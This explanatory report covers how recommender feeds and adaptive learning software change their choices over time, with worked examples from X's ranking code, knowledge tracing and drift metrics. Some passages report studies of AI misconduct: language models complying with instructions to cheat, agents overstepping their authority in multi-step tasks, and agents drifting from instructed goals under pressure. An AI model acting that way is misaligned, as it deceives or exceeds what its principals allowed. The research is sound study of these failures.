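# Delegating behaviour to adaptive AI: decision drift in recommender and personalised learning systems

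## How feeds and teaching programs choose, and how their choices change

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a collection too large to browse. The items might be posts in a social feed, clips in a video app or goods in an online shop. An adaptive teaching program picks exercises in much the same way. It continually updates an estimate of what each pupil knows, called a learner model, and uses it to choose the next exercise or let the pupil move on. In both cases, an organisation, called the operator, runs the system and gives it an ongoing job, without anyone approving each choice.

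Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this arrangement. A useful name for it is behavioural delegation, which means handing a system a continuing course of action, with discretion over each choice, instead of one decision or a fixed rule. The system's choices change over time. A feed that showed mostly football in March may show mostly politics in June, and a maths program that let pupils past fractions after two correct answers may start to require three. Decision drift is such a change in what a system chooses, measured against a stated earlier reference point. Its possible causes depend on how these systems choose.

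### The shared cycle

Mateescu's *Educating for Adaptive AI Awareness* (2025) groups recommender platforms and personalised learning environments together as adaptive systems. The grouping fits because both repeat the same cycle. They record what a person does, estimate something from the record, make a choice, and record the reaction.

The "For You" feed on X, the social network once called Twitter, makes a good example because the company publishes much of the code. As X (2026) describes the process, each request for the feed starts by fetching the user's recent likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts the user follows. The software then collects candidate posts, some from followed accounts and some from the rest of the platform, and throws out duplicates, blocked authors and posts the user has already seen. For every post that survives, a model predicts the probability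 of fifteen reactions, from a like to a complaint. A formula turns these into one score,

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i),$$

where the ranking weight $w_i$ is positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones. After some adjustments, the software sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones. What the user does with them goes into the record, and the next request starts from there.

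The stored record of one user's past behaviour is that user's history. The policy is the mapping from what the system knows about a case to the choice it makes, or to the probabilities of its choices. In symbols, one can write the policy as

$$\pi(a \mid h, C;\ \theta, w),$$

the probability of choosing item $a$ given a history $h$ and a set of available candidates $C$. Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters that the model has learned from data, and $w$ for whatever the operator sets by hand, such as the ranking weights.

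Neither feeds nor teaching programs can directly observe what their operators ultimately care about, such as interest or understanding, so designers use a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the aim. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most platforms learn from purchases, search patterns and time spent on an item, because few users give explicit ratings. Teaching programs usually use correct answers as the proxy. A proxy can fail to reflect the aim. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

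Retraining means fitting the model again, periodically or continuously, on newly collected data. It replaces $\theta$ and so changes the policy, whereas a longer history leaves the policy unchanged. Mateescu contrasts a classifier, which returns the same output for the same input, with a recommender, which does not. This is right if "input" means only what the user does at the moment of asking. If the input also includes the history, a recommender with frozen parameters is as repeatable as a classifier, apart from any randomness its designers added deliberately.

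So five things can change a system's choices: additions to the user's history, retraining of the parameters, deliberate exploration, the operator's edits to the objective or the code, and the arrival of new content and users. Several of these usually happen at once. They are easiest to see separately in a small teaching program.

### History and retraining in a teaching program

Many teaching programs estimate what a pupil knows using Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s. It treats a skill as something a pupil either has or lacks, and it tracks the probability $P$ that the pupil has it. The method needs a starting value for $P$ and three other numbers. The slip rate $s$ is the chance that a pupil who knows the skill still answers wrongly. The guess rate $g$ is the chance that a pupil who lacks it answers correctly. The learning rate $t$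 is the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill picks it up during one exercise.

After a correct answer the program first revises $P$ by Bayes' rule,

$$P' = \frac{P(1-s)}{P(1-s) + (1-P)\,g},$$

and then allows for learning on the way to the next question:

$$P_{\text{new}} = P' + (1-P')\,t.$$

Suppose the program starts with a 0.40 probability that a pupil knows a skill, and moves on once this estimate reaches 0.95. The slip rate is 0.10, the guess rate is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15. If the pupil answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the learning step raises this to about 0.79. After a second correct answer, Bayes' rule gives 0.943 and the learning step raises it to 0.952, so the program moves on to the next skill.

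If the operator refits the model on a new year's data and the guess rate comes out higher, at 0.30, correct answers become weaker evidence, and the same two are no longer enough. The rate might rise because the new exercises offer fewer answer options or because more pupils look the answers up.

| Guess rate | Start | After one correct answer | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.952, moves on | – |
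| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.90, keeps drilling | 0.97, moves on |

Within a row, the values change because the pupil's record grows while the policy stays fixed. The rows differ from each other because the model differs. A pupil who had got the second question wrong under the original settings would also have dropped back to 0.42 and been given more drill. A parent watching the pupil work could not tell that drill from the drill caused by the refit. Distinguishing them requires both the pupil's answers and the model's parameters.

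The operator chose the 0.95 threshold, so it belongs to neither category. If the operator lowered it to 0.90 after the refit, the pupil with two correct answers, whose estimate is 0.901, would pass again. The program's visible behaviour would be the same as before the refit, although the model and the threshold had both changed.

### How often industry retrains

A school program might go a year between refits, but large recommenders work on a much shorter timescale. The fullest public account of one, *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), describes a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built for its commercial recommendation product. The paper starts from the observation that a user's interests can shift within minutes, so a model trained on last week's behaviour is already out of date.

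Monolith first trains on stored data, then continues training after deployment. One queue logs what users do, and another logs the features the model had for each request. A program called a joiner matches the two to make training examples. This can take days, because a user may buy an item long after first seeing it. A training server learns from the examples as they arrive and regularly sends its updated parameters to the servers that answer users' requests.

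A complete model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy at every update, so Monolith sends only what has changed. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual users and items. About every minute, the system sends out the embeddings that have received new training. The parameters of the shared neural network change more slowly, and Monolith updates them once a day, preferably around midnight, when traffic is low. The live model therefore nearly always combines user and item data a minute old with a network that may date from the day before, which makes it hard to say which version of the model produced a given choice.

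Liu and colleagues tested whether updating a model more often improves its predictions. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly picked positive example, such as an item someone clicked, above a randomly picked negative one. On a public advertising dataset, a model that was never updated scored about 79.4 per cent. Updating every five hours gave 79.66, every hour 79.78, and every half hour 79.80. In a live comparison on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days. The gains in the two tests are far apart, so I trust their direction more than their size. Both tests measure how well the model predicts clicks, which is a proxy, and neither shows whether users were better served.

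X works in a similar way today. It trains the production version of its ranking model continuously on real-time data, according to *Phoenix*, the company's documentation for the model. Outsiders get a smaller model, frozen at one point in that training, with an editable sample history of three sports posts. Changing the history and rerunning the program changes the ranking while the parameters stay the same, so outsiders can see the effect of history alone. They cannot isolate that effect on the live service, because its parameters keep changing.

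### Exploration

A system that always shows whatever has done best so far learns nothing about the alternatives. Designers therefore make some systems try uncertain options on purpose, and the standard tool for this is a bandit algorithm. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by playing it.

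In its simplest version, with two videos to choose between, the algorithm goes round like this:

1. For each video, keep the number of showings and the share of viewers who watched to the end.
2. Nine times out of ten, show the video with the higher share. Otherwise pick one of the two at random.
3. Note whether the viewer finishes.
4. Update the figures for the video just shown, leave the other's alone, and go back to step 2.

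Suppose 20 of 50 viewers have finished video A, a share of 0.40, and 1 of 4 has finished video B, or 0.25. The algorithm now shows A with probability 0.95 and B with probability 0.05, since half of its random picks are also A. Eventually it shows B to two more viewers, and both happen to finish it, which raises B's share to 3 of 6, or 0.50. From the next request on, the algorithm shows B with probability 0.95.

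Exploration produces two sorts of change. Two people with identical histories may see different videos because of a random draw, but the policy is the set of probabilities, so it has not changed. The switch from A to B is a real change of policy, based on two viewers. More refined bandits guard against such hasty reversals. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws a plausible success rate for each option from a distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates, and shows the option with the highest draw. Experiments become rarer as the estimates become more certain. Contextual bandits add information about the user, so they can favour different options for different people. A teaching program can use the same methods to choose between, say, a worked example and a hint.

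X has a cruder device with a related purpose. As Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports, the code that the company released in August contains a boost for new authors. It lifts a post less than a day old, with few views so far and from an account with at most 1,000 followers, to somewhere around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. Some of the settings differ between experimental groups of users. A post in fifteenth place collects reactions it would never have collected in five-hundredth, and those reactions are data for the next round of training. (Such loops between choices and data have dynamics of their own.)

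### The operator's edits

The changes described so far happen without anyone deciding that the system should behave differently, but operators also often change its behaviour deliberately. After Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms tend to adjust the weights in such formulas frequently, and that Twitter had already updated the file once since publishing it.

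Antipov lists ranking weights from X's current code, released on 13 August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have taken it. X's developers added this clarification the next day, after some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

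These numbers have changed since. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of a chatbot, gives the "not interested" weight in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* as −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. This is one person's reading of a large code base, but the August starting point matches Antipov's. The first two increases after August are exactly 10 per cent each, which suggests that someone adjusted the weight by hand.

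Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" rose by 29 per cent relative to the weight for a copied link, which stayed at 20. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to about 79, because the weight for a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708. Mick describes the latest step as increasing the penalty, which is only half right for the whole period. Since a ranking depends only on how scores compare, the effect of the edits differs from post to post.

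Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts even when the user, the posts and the model's predictions stay the same. In an invented example, post A has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of "not interested". Post B has a 0.35 per cent chance that the viewer copies the link, and no other reaction is likely. Under the August weights, A scores 0.100 − 0.043 = 0.057 and B scores 0.070, so B ranks higher. Under the December weights, A scores 0.142 − 0.056 = 0.086 and B still scores 0.070, so A ranks higher.

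Edits can change more than the weights. In July 2026, X began to favour replies from people the reader follows, Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). That would change the proxy itself. A similar proxy may already be in place. Mick found that the December formula included a score for finishing a video with a weight of zero, so the operator could start using a new proxy by changing one number.

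Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, presented the August release as a way to let people audit the ranking. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the published code less transparent than it appears. Earlier versions contained readable references to Musk's own posts and to the two American parties, whereas a learned model now controls the selection. His objection is a good one, since X itself says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, leaving the model to infer relevance from users' behaviour. The August code still halves an author's score with each further appearance in a feed, down to a floor of one quarter, and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Anyone can read those rules and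 notice when they change, but retraining can strengthen or remove a preference in the model's learned parameters without any edit to the code.

### The outside world

A system's choices would change even if nobody edited or retrained it. Antipov notes that X drops posts older than 48 hours before ranking, so the whole set of candidates is replaced within two days. Two days after someone examined a frozen policy, it would be choosing among posts that did not exist at the time. If an election had started in the meantime, the feed would fill with politics because people were posting more about it.

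A system has no history for new users, so it has to start from a default. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, this default is the starting value of 0.40. That value may suit the pupils whose data the operator used to fit it but be too low for a school where most children met the topic a year earlier. The program would drill those children longer than they need, although nothing inside it had changed.

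In systems that retrain, changes in the outside world also change the parameters. Monolith creates embeddings for new users and items once they have appeared often enough, and deletes those that have been inactive for a set period. The model may therefore have nothing left on a person who returns after a long absence. Engineers call the underlying shift in the data concept drift. Liu and colleagues train online because of it, updating the model quickly so that its predictions stay accurate.

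### Language models and stored memory

Language models fit the same scheme, though some of the parts look different. X adapted its ranking model from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's firm xAI. The ranking model processes a user's past actions as a sequence, much as a chatbot processes words. In the small public version, the sequence holds 127 items.

A chatbot-based tutor's parameters normally stay fixed between releases, but the text it receives changes from one lesson to the next. That text includes the conversation so far and, if the product has a memory, notes saved from earlier sessions. In many designs the model writes these notes itself, so they hold a summary ("struggles with negative numbers") where knowledge tracing would hold the student's answers. A mistaken note can keep affecting lessons until it is rewritten, whereas a few correct answers will pull a numerical estimate back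 up. Unless the designers add a separate learner model, the tutor has no such estimate to inspect or compare with a threshold.

Retraining such a tutor tends to happen in jumps, when the operator replaces one model with its successor. Given the same notes, the new model may teach the pupil a different lesson, just as the refitted guess rate led to a different decision on the same two answers. The operator can also edit the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness too, so the same pupil might get two different explanations of the same thing on two evenings. This randomness counts as exploration in the bandit sense only if someone scores the results and uses them to adjust later choices.

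Recommenders that keep a written memory of the user's tastes work similarly, and may give the user some control. Mateescu proposes that people should be able to inspect and edit the preferences a system has inferred about them, and to undo interactions they regret. A text memory makes this fairly easy to build, since the user can read a note and delete it. Deleting a note changes the history but not the model, the operator's instructions or the objective.

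## Handing over behaviour instead of a single decision

Researchers use "delegation" for very different handovers. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), it means accepting an AI system's answer unchanged, such as a suggested sentence in Google Docs. The writer can read the sentence first, and the handover ends when they accept it. People using a recommender feed or an adaptive maths program can't preview its choices in this way, and the handover has no fixed end.

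### Open and closed delegation

Economists describe delegation as a relation between a principal and an agent who is supposed to act on the principal's behalf. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that the agent needs some discretion to be useful. An agent with better knowledge or more time than the principal can apply them only if it is free to choose. The same freedom does damage when the agent's goals differ from the principal's. With a human agent, economists usually take those goals as given and look for incentives. With an AI system, someone has to supply the goals, and this can go wrong at three points: working out what the principal wants, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to turn it into the right actions.

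The less fully a principal specifies a task, the more discretion the agent has. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes closed delegation, in which the principal lays down the steps ("set exercises 4 to 9"), from open delegation, in which the principal names only a result ("get her through fractions by Easter"). An instruction can also leave open when to act, as in "give her a hint if she needs one". Falcone and Castelfranchi consider some openness unavoidable, because the principal rarely has the local, up-to-date knowledge that the task requires. The principal can also check the work, pass the checking to a third party, leave it to the agent or give it up altogether, and the agent's autonomy grows with each check that the principal gives up.

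Behavioural delegation is open delegation in which the delegate's way of acting is still forming after the handover. A satnav told to find the quickest way home has an open task, since the driver does not pick the streets, but it may use the same method every day. The driver does not know what traffic the satnav will meet. When a school adopts a program that its vendor refits every year, neither the school nor the vendor knows the program's future parameters and settings. Falcone and Castelfranchi left such changes over time to later work.

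Some of that work has now appeared, mostly about AI agents that carry out office tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) observes that users give these agents vague instructions in ordinary language and so hand over much of the authority over how to do the job. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes describing delegation as a sequence that records, at each moment, how much control the user has transferred, how much the user checks, and whether the user takes control back. Nobody has yet fitted this template to data, but it sensibly allows that a teacher who hands over every exercise and steps in promptly may oversee a program better than one who hands over a little and never checks.

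### Authority, legitimacy and the delegation spectrum

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, define delegation more strictly in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. In their definition, delegation transfers authority, responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as splitting up a task and passing on the pieces. Who is accountable when the delegate's behaviour has changed is a harder question, which this report discusses later. They describe tasks along several dimensions, and a feed fits awkwardly on most of them. Their longest tasks run for days or weeks, while a feed runs for years. Success is largely a matter of taste and difficult to verify, which in their view calls for either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A user can easily undo a single bad post by scrolling past it, but can't recover a year of evenings spent on the feed.

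*Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu, September 2026) proposes five conditions for such a handover to be legitimate. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how a maths program could fail each one.

| Condition | What it requires | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | People decide what they hand over and can take it back | The vendor switches on automatic exercise selection by default |
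| Bounded scope | The system's authority has clear limits | A program bought to pick exercises starts deciding who moves up a class |
| Intelligible oversight | People can reconstruct what the system did and why | A teacher cannot find out why a pupil got more drill |
| Contestability | People can interrupt, revise or refuse | The teacher sees the reason, disagrees, and has no override |
| Preserved capacities | People stay practised enough to supervise | The teacher no longer forms a view of what each pupil knows |

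The last condition concerns loss of skill, and the classroom evidence on it comes later in this report. The second condition is the hardest for adaptive systems to keep meeting, as Mateescu says. A system can meet it on the first day and violate it in the second year, even if the people who authorised the system make no new decision.

Mateescu is mainly worried about background delegation, in which a system keeps working while its user attends to something else. His early example is Calendar.help, an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Users let it negotiate dates, but they saw the messages and could step in. Newer products such as Microsoft's Copilot Actions book tables and buy tickets out of the user's sight. Mateescu contrasts these with systems that recommend and leave the action to a person. This distinction is hard to apply to feeds, because a feed's whole job is to choose and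 order posts, and it has done that before the user sees anything.

In the Spotify position paper *Who Are We Recommending To?*, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) place recommendation tasks on a delegation spectrum. A task suits full delegation if the user can state the preferences in advance, a machine can check the outcome, and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions. "What should I watch tonight?" fails the first two, and they rate it low for delegation, with the human as the judge.

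Their ratings do not quite follow their own rule. Choosing a family health-insurance plan gets a higher delegation rating than a morning news briefing, although the two score the same on preferences and checkability and the insurance has higher stakes. A bigger problem for feeds is that the spectrum rates decisions one at a time. A viewer who picks one of ten suggested films has kept the final choice, but the system has already discarded the rest of the catalogue, and it does so again every night. People do seem to distinguish the final choice from the selection that precedes it. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) separated how much work an AI system should do from where the authority to decide should lie. They also valued taking part for its own sake, so a viewer could well enjoy choosing a film without thinking about how the ten were selected.

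### What open instructions do to the person giving them

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence on how the form of an instruction matters. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent per point reported, so reporting a 1 as a 6 paid five cents extra. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to have a machine report for them, and the researchers varied the form of the instructions they could give it. A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half chose to delegate, and their results were nearly the same as those in the first study.

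| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
| A machine, by rule | Set the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A machine, by example | Picked one of three datasets to train it on | about 50% |
| A machine, by goal | Turned a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that honesty declined because delegation made cheating morally easier. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would in a written rule. The scoring may explain part of the last drop, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have scored 14 per cent. But the main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of these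 categories.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in plain English for a human or a language model. In the dice task, they did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a tax-reporting game, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and humans to declare 85.0 per cent, a small difference. The agents' compliance differed far more. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the time, although refusing cost them money. The language models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax game and 95 per cent in the dice task. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

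In a feed, the operator is in the position of the person at the dial, picking a goal such as viewing time and leaving the means to the model. The experiments make it plausible that operators will accept behaviour from a goal-driven system that they would not write down as a rule. They do not cover users, who do not set the dial, or drift, because the die-rolling machines were simple programs that learned nothing from one report to the next. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent by looking at its past reports, and they preferred the dishonest ones. That is closer to what an operator does when it compares two versions of a model and keeps the one with the better figures, though the operator can seldom tell from a feed's figures how the model achieved them.

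Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that people bargain more fairly through an agent they have programmed. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar benefit in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The review attributes the benefit to commitment, since owners cannot change course in anger once the agent is running. If that is right, the benefit depends on the agent continuing to act as programmed, which is not guaranteed when a system retrains.

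### Does scrolling delegate anything?

A person flicking through a video app has given it no instruction. In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, one party counts on something another will do anyway, without a request or an agreement, as a cyclist might ride in the shelter of a lorry. Strict delegation requires both sides to know of the arrangement and accept it. Someone who opens the app expecting to be amused delegates weakly, but someone who opens it out of habit, with no aim in mind, does not delegate even in that sense.

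Mateescu holds that delegation cannot legitimately arise from passive use or from accepting a platform's general terms. The two positions are compatible because one concerns reliance and the other authorisation, and the scroller relies on the feed while having authorised almost nothing. The explicit delegation comes from the operator, which gave the system its objective and can withdraw it.

Platforms have begun to let users give explicit instructions. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) invites people to write "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that Facebook users can now add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. Such a request is real delegation, and fairly open, but its reach is limited. According to Technology Magazine's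 *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, it is engagement with the resulting posts that should teach the main Threads algorithm to keep showing them. If a user asks for less football and then lingers on a football clip, the lingering may affect the feed for longer than the request does.

### Who is the principal of a maths program?

Pupil, teacher, school and vendor all have some claim to be the principal. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) identifies the principal as whoever keeps the authority to revoke or override the system's goals. Owning the system or having written its goals is not enough by itself. The pupil does not qualify, although the program exists for the pupil's benefit. The school qualifies because it can stop using the program, and so does the vendor, which can change the mastery threshold at any time.

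How much control the teacher keeps depends on the product. OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021) adapts the six levels of automation used for self-driving cars. At level 2, Snappet picks problems while the teacher monitors everything. At level 3, Cognitive Tutor also gives feedback on each step of a solution, and the teacher steps in when a pupil stalls. At level 4, MathSpring guides a pupil through goals, instruction and practice, and the teacher neither controls nor monitors the software within its subject. The scale describes how control passes from teacher to technology but leaves out the vendor, whose influence over the lesson grows with each level.

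The most workable answer is a two-link chain in which the school is the vendor's principal and the vendor, as operator, is the software's principal. Teachers exercise the school's authority as far as the product allows. If a refit makes the program require three correct answers instead of two, that is a decision at the link between vendor and software, and the school may never hear of it.

Parents are not automatically part of this chain. In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a suit by three Kansas mothers who accused a learning-software company of collecting and selling their families' data without consent. IXL wanted the dispute to go to arbitration under terms it had shared with the school districts. The court held that the schools had not acted as the parents' agents, so their acceptance did not bind the parents. It left open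 whether the parents had bound themselves by letting their children keep using IXL after learning of the terms, and it put the burden on them to show that this use was involuntary. The judges noted that Kansas requires children to attend school but not to use IXL. The ruling sets no precedent and concerns arbitration, not teaching, but it shows how a family that never chose a program might still be found to have accepted its terms.

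### Consent to a policy that does not exist yet

Authorising a delegate means agreeing, at least roughly, to how it will act. When a school adopts an adaptive program, the policy that the program will follow in two years does not exist yet, because it depends on answers that pupils have not given and edits that the vendor has not thought of. Better disclosure would not help, since nobody has the information. On this argument, the school can consent to today's policy but not to its successors. The California statute at issue in the IXL case reflects a similar intuition, since it treats accepting a benefit as consent to the obligations "so far as the facts are known, or ought to be known".

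Employers routinely delegate behaviour they cannot fully predict. A head teacher who hires a new graduate cannot know how that person will teach in five years, but nobody thinks the contract void, because the head has agreed to a role with limits and supervision. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) makes the same point about institutions, which approve rules instead of every action, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The system may act inside the envelope and must ask at its edge. Beyond the edge, it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

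This reply refutes the claim that nobody can ever consent to behaviour that has not yet formed. It works less well for feeds and teaching programs, because an envelope defined by permitted actions doesn't limit how often each is taken. If a feed may show any lawful post, its share of politics can rise from 5 to 50 per cent without any post breaking the rule. The agreement would also have to limit the mix, and someone would have to monitor it.

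The comparison with employees also makes the software look better than it should. An employee may refuse an improper instruction, as most of the human agents did when Köbis and colleagues' participants told them to cheat outright. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an old term from management theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of orders that a delegate carries out without scrutiny. The language models' zone was much wider than the human agents'. A graduate teacher also changes gradually, in front of colleagues, and in only one classroom. A closer comparison would be an agency that supplies the same teacher to every school in the county and may replace that teacher overnight with someone of the same name. A school could reasonably sign such a contract, but it would want notice of the replacement and the right to reject the new teacher.

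## What decision drift is, and what it is not

A school that wants to be notified when its maths program changes has to specify how much change should trigger a notice. Quantifying decision drift requires the system's choices at the stated reference point, its current choices, and a way to measure the difference between them.

### Measuring the distance

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, measure changes in data with the total variation distance, and the same formula works for choices. If $p(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$ at the reference point and $q(a)$ is the probability now, the distance is

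$$D(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

The distance is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the old and new choices have nothing in common. The formula halves the sum because it counts each percentage point that moves from one option to another twice. Webb and colleagues also like that the formula is symmetric, so the distance from March to June is the same as the distance from June to March.

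Suppose a user's feed at launch is 50 per cent sport, 40 per cent comedy and 10 per cent dieting. By week 12, the shares are 35, 30 and 35 per cent. The differences are 15, 10 and 25 points. Half their sum is 25 points, so the distance is 0.25. Restoring the launch mix would mean replacing a quarter of the posts.

Both the model and the user's history have changed in those twelve weeks. To separate their effects, the operator can run the launch-day history through the new model, with the same stock of posts to choose from. Suppose the resulting feed is 45, 37 and 18 per cent. It is 0.08 from the launch feed, and the changed model accounts for that difference because the history is the same. It is 0.17 from the week-12 feed, and that difference comes from the changed history.

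The operator could also start by running the week-12 history through the launch model. The table adds an invented result for that run. Each cell gives the percentages of sport, comedy and dieting.

| | Launch-day history | Week-12 history |
|---|---|---|
| Launch model | 50 / 40 / 10 | 44 / 36 / 20 |
| Week-12 model | 45 / 37 / 18 | 35 / 30 / 35 |

In this order, the history accounts for 0.10 and the model for 0.15, nearly double the model's 0.08 in the other order. Both splits are valid. The new model alone adds 8 points of dieting and the new history alone adds 10, but together they add 25. The other 7 points appear only when the new model is combined with the new history, perhaps because the new model reacts more strongly to the same few clicks on diet clips. Anyone who reports a split should therefore state the order of comparison or report both orders.

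In both orders the parts add up to 0.25, but only because each category keeps moving in one direction. If the new model had turned the launch-day history into 60, 35 and 5 per cent, the parts would have been 0.10 and 0.30, for a total of 0.40. The parts can add up to more than the whole, but never less.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses this property to separate the magnitude of a drift, the distance from start to end, from its path length, the sum of all the steps on the way. If the feed moved to 35/30/35 in January and back to 50/40/10 by spring, the magnitude would be 0 and the path length at least 0.50. An overseer who compared only the start and end would miss both changes.

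### What the number depends on

The distance depends on how finely one sorts the choices. Webb and colleagues (2017) prove that it can only stay the same or grow as one takes more attributes of the data into account, and they warn that many small differences push it towards 1 in detailed data. On X, where all the posts are replaced within two days, a comparison of individual posts would soon give a distance of 1 even if the policy had stayed the same. With broad categories, the distance can stay the same despite a real change. For example, comedy could remain at 40 per cent of a feed while the jokes became much crueller.

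The amount of drift measured also depends on which periods are compared. In a set of airline records, Webb and colleagues found large changes from Friday to Saturday but hardly any between the first week and the second, because the flights followed a weekly cycle. Someone who compares a Friday feed with a Saturday feed may likewise find drift that only reflects the weekend.

Averages over many users can hide drift altogether. Suppose one user's feed goes from 70 per cent sport and 30 per cent comedy to the reverse, while another user's feed does the opposite. The distance is 0.40 for each user, but 0 for the average feed, which is half sport and half comedy at both times. To measure drift in individual feeds, an overseer has to compute the distance for each person first and average afterwards.

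### Changes that resemble drift

Engineers mostly use "drift" for changes in data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the inputs a system receives, from real drift, a change in how those inputs relate to the outcome. Virtual drift is also called covariate shift, and "concept drift" sometimes means real drift alone and sometimes either kind. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses the example of a person reading news. The drift is real if the reader's interests change while the supply of articles stays the same, and virtual if the articles change while the interests stay the same. Both terms describe the world in which a system works, whereas decision drift describes what the system does.

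Decision drift is also different from falling accuracy. A system can become less accurate without any change in its policy, and changing the policy can be the remedy. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation. When the rule linking inputs to outcomes changed, a model left alone scored 60 per cent and a model that retrained scored 86 per cent. When only the inputs changed, the scores were 89.4 per cent without retraining and 89.6 per cent with it, although retraining used 2,000 labelled examples.

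A preference shift is a change in what the user wants. The user in the example may have decided to lose weight in week 3, with the feed following. Or the feed may have changed first, while the user cared no more about dieting than before. The distance is 0.25 in both cases, so telling them apart requires other methods, described later in this report.

Random variation can also look like drift, because an outsider sees posts but not probabilities. If the launch policy stays the same and someone samples 20 posts on each of two days, the distance between the samples will average about 0.16 by chance alone. With 2,000 posts a day, the average distance falls to about 0.02.

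Repeating the same test also helps rule out chance. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports how often AI agents overstepped their authority in multi-step tasks, with four runs of each task. Each model's overall rate barely varied from run to run, with a standard deviation below 0.02, but random errors could also produce a steady rate over many tasks. The stronger evidence is that on tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 per cent of the runs.

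Some writers use "decision drift" to mean something else. Malott, in *Silent Decision Drift*, means the gradual movement of authority from people to systems, as when a recommendation becomes the default and managers stop questioning it. A working paper by Ma lists decision drift among the risks of delegating judgment to AI agents, next to "judgment surrender". *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for changes in people, including changes in what they hand over to AI and how often they check it. Such changes can happen even when the system's choices stay the same. For example, a bank's staff may slowly stop reading loan files because the scoring model has always been reliable.

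### Goal drift in language-model agents

The closest idea in research on AI agents is goal drift, which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define in *Technical Report* as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over time. They had language models manage a simulated share portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, then used news items and emails to push them towards an opposing goal, such as lowering carbon emissions. The main score compared each run with a baseline run without this pressure, so an agent that put 80 per cent of its budget into suitable shares in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent.

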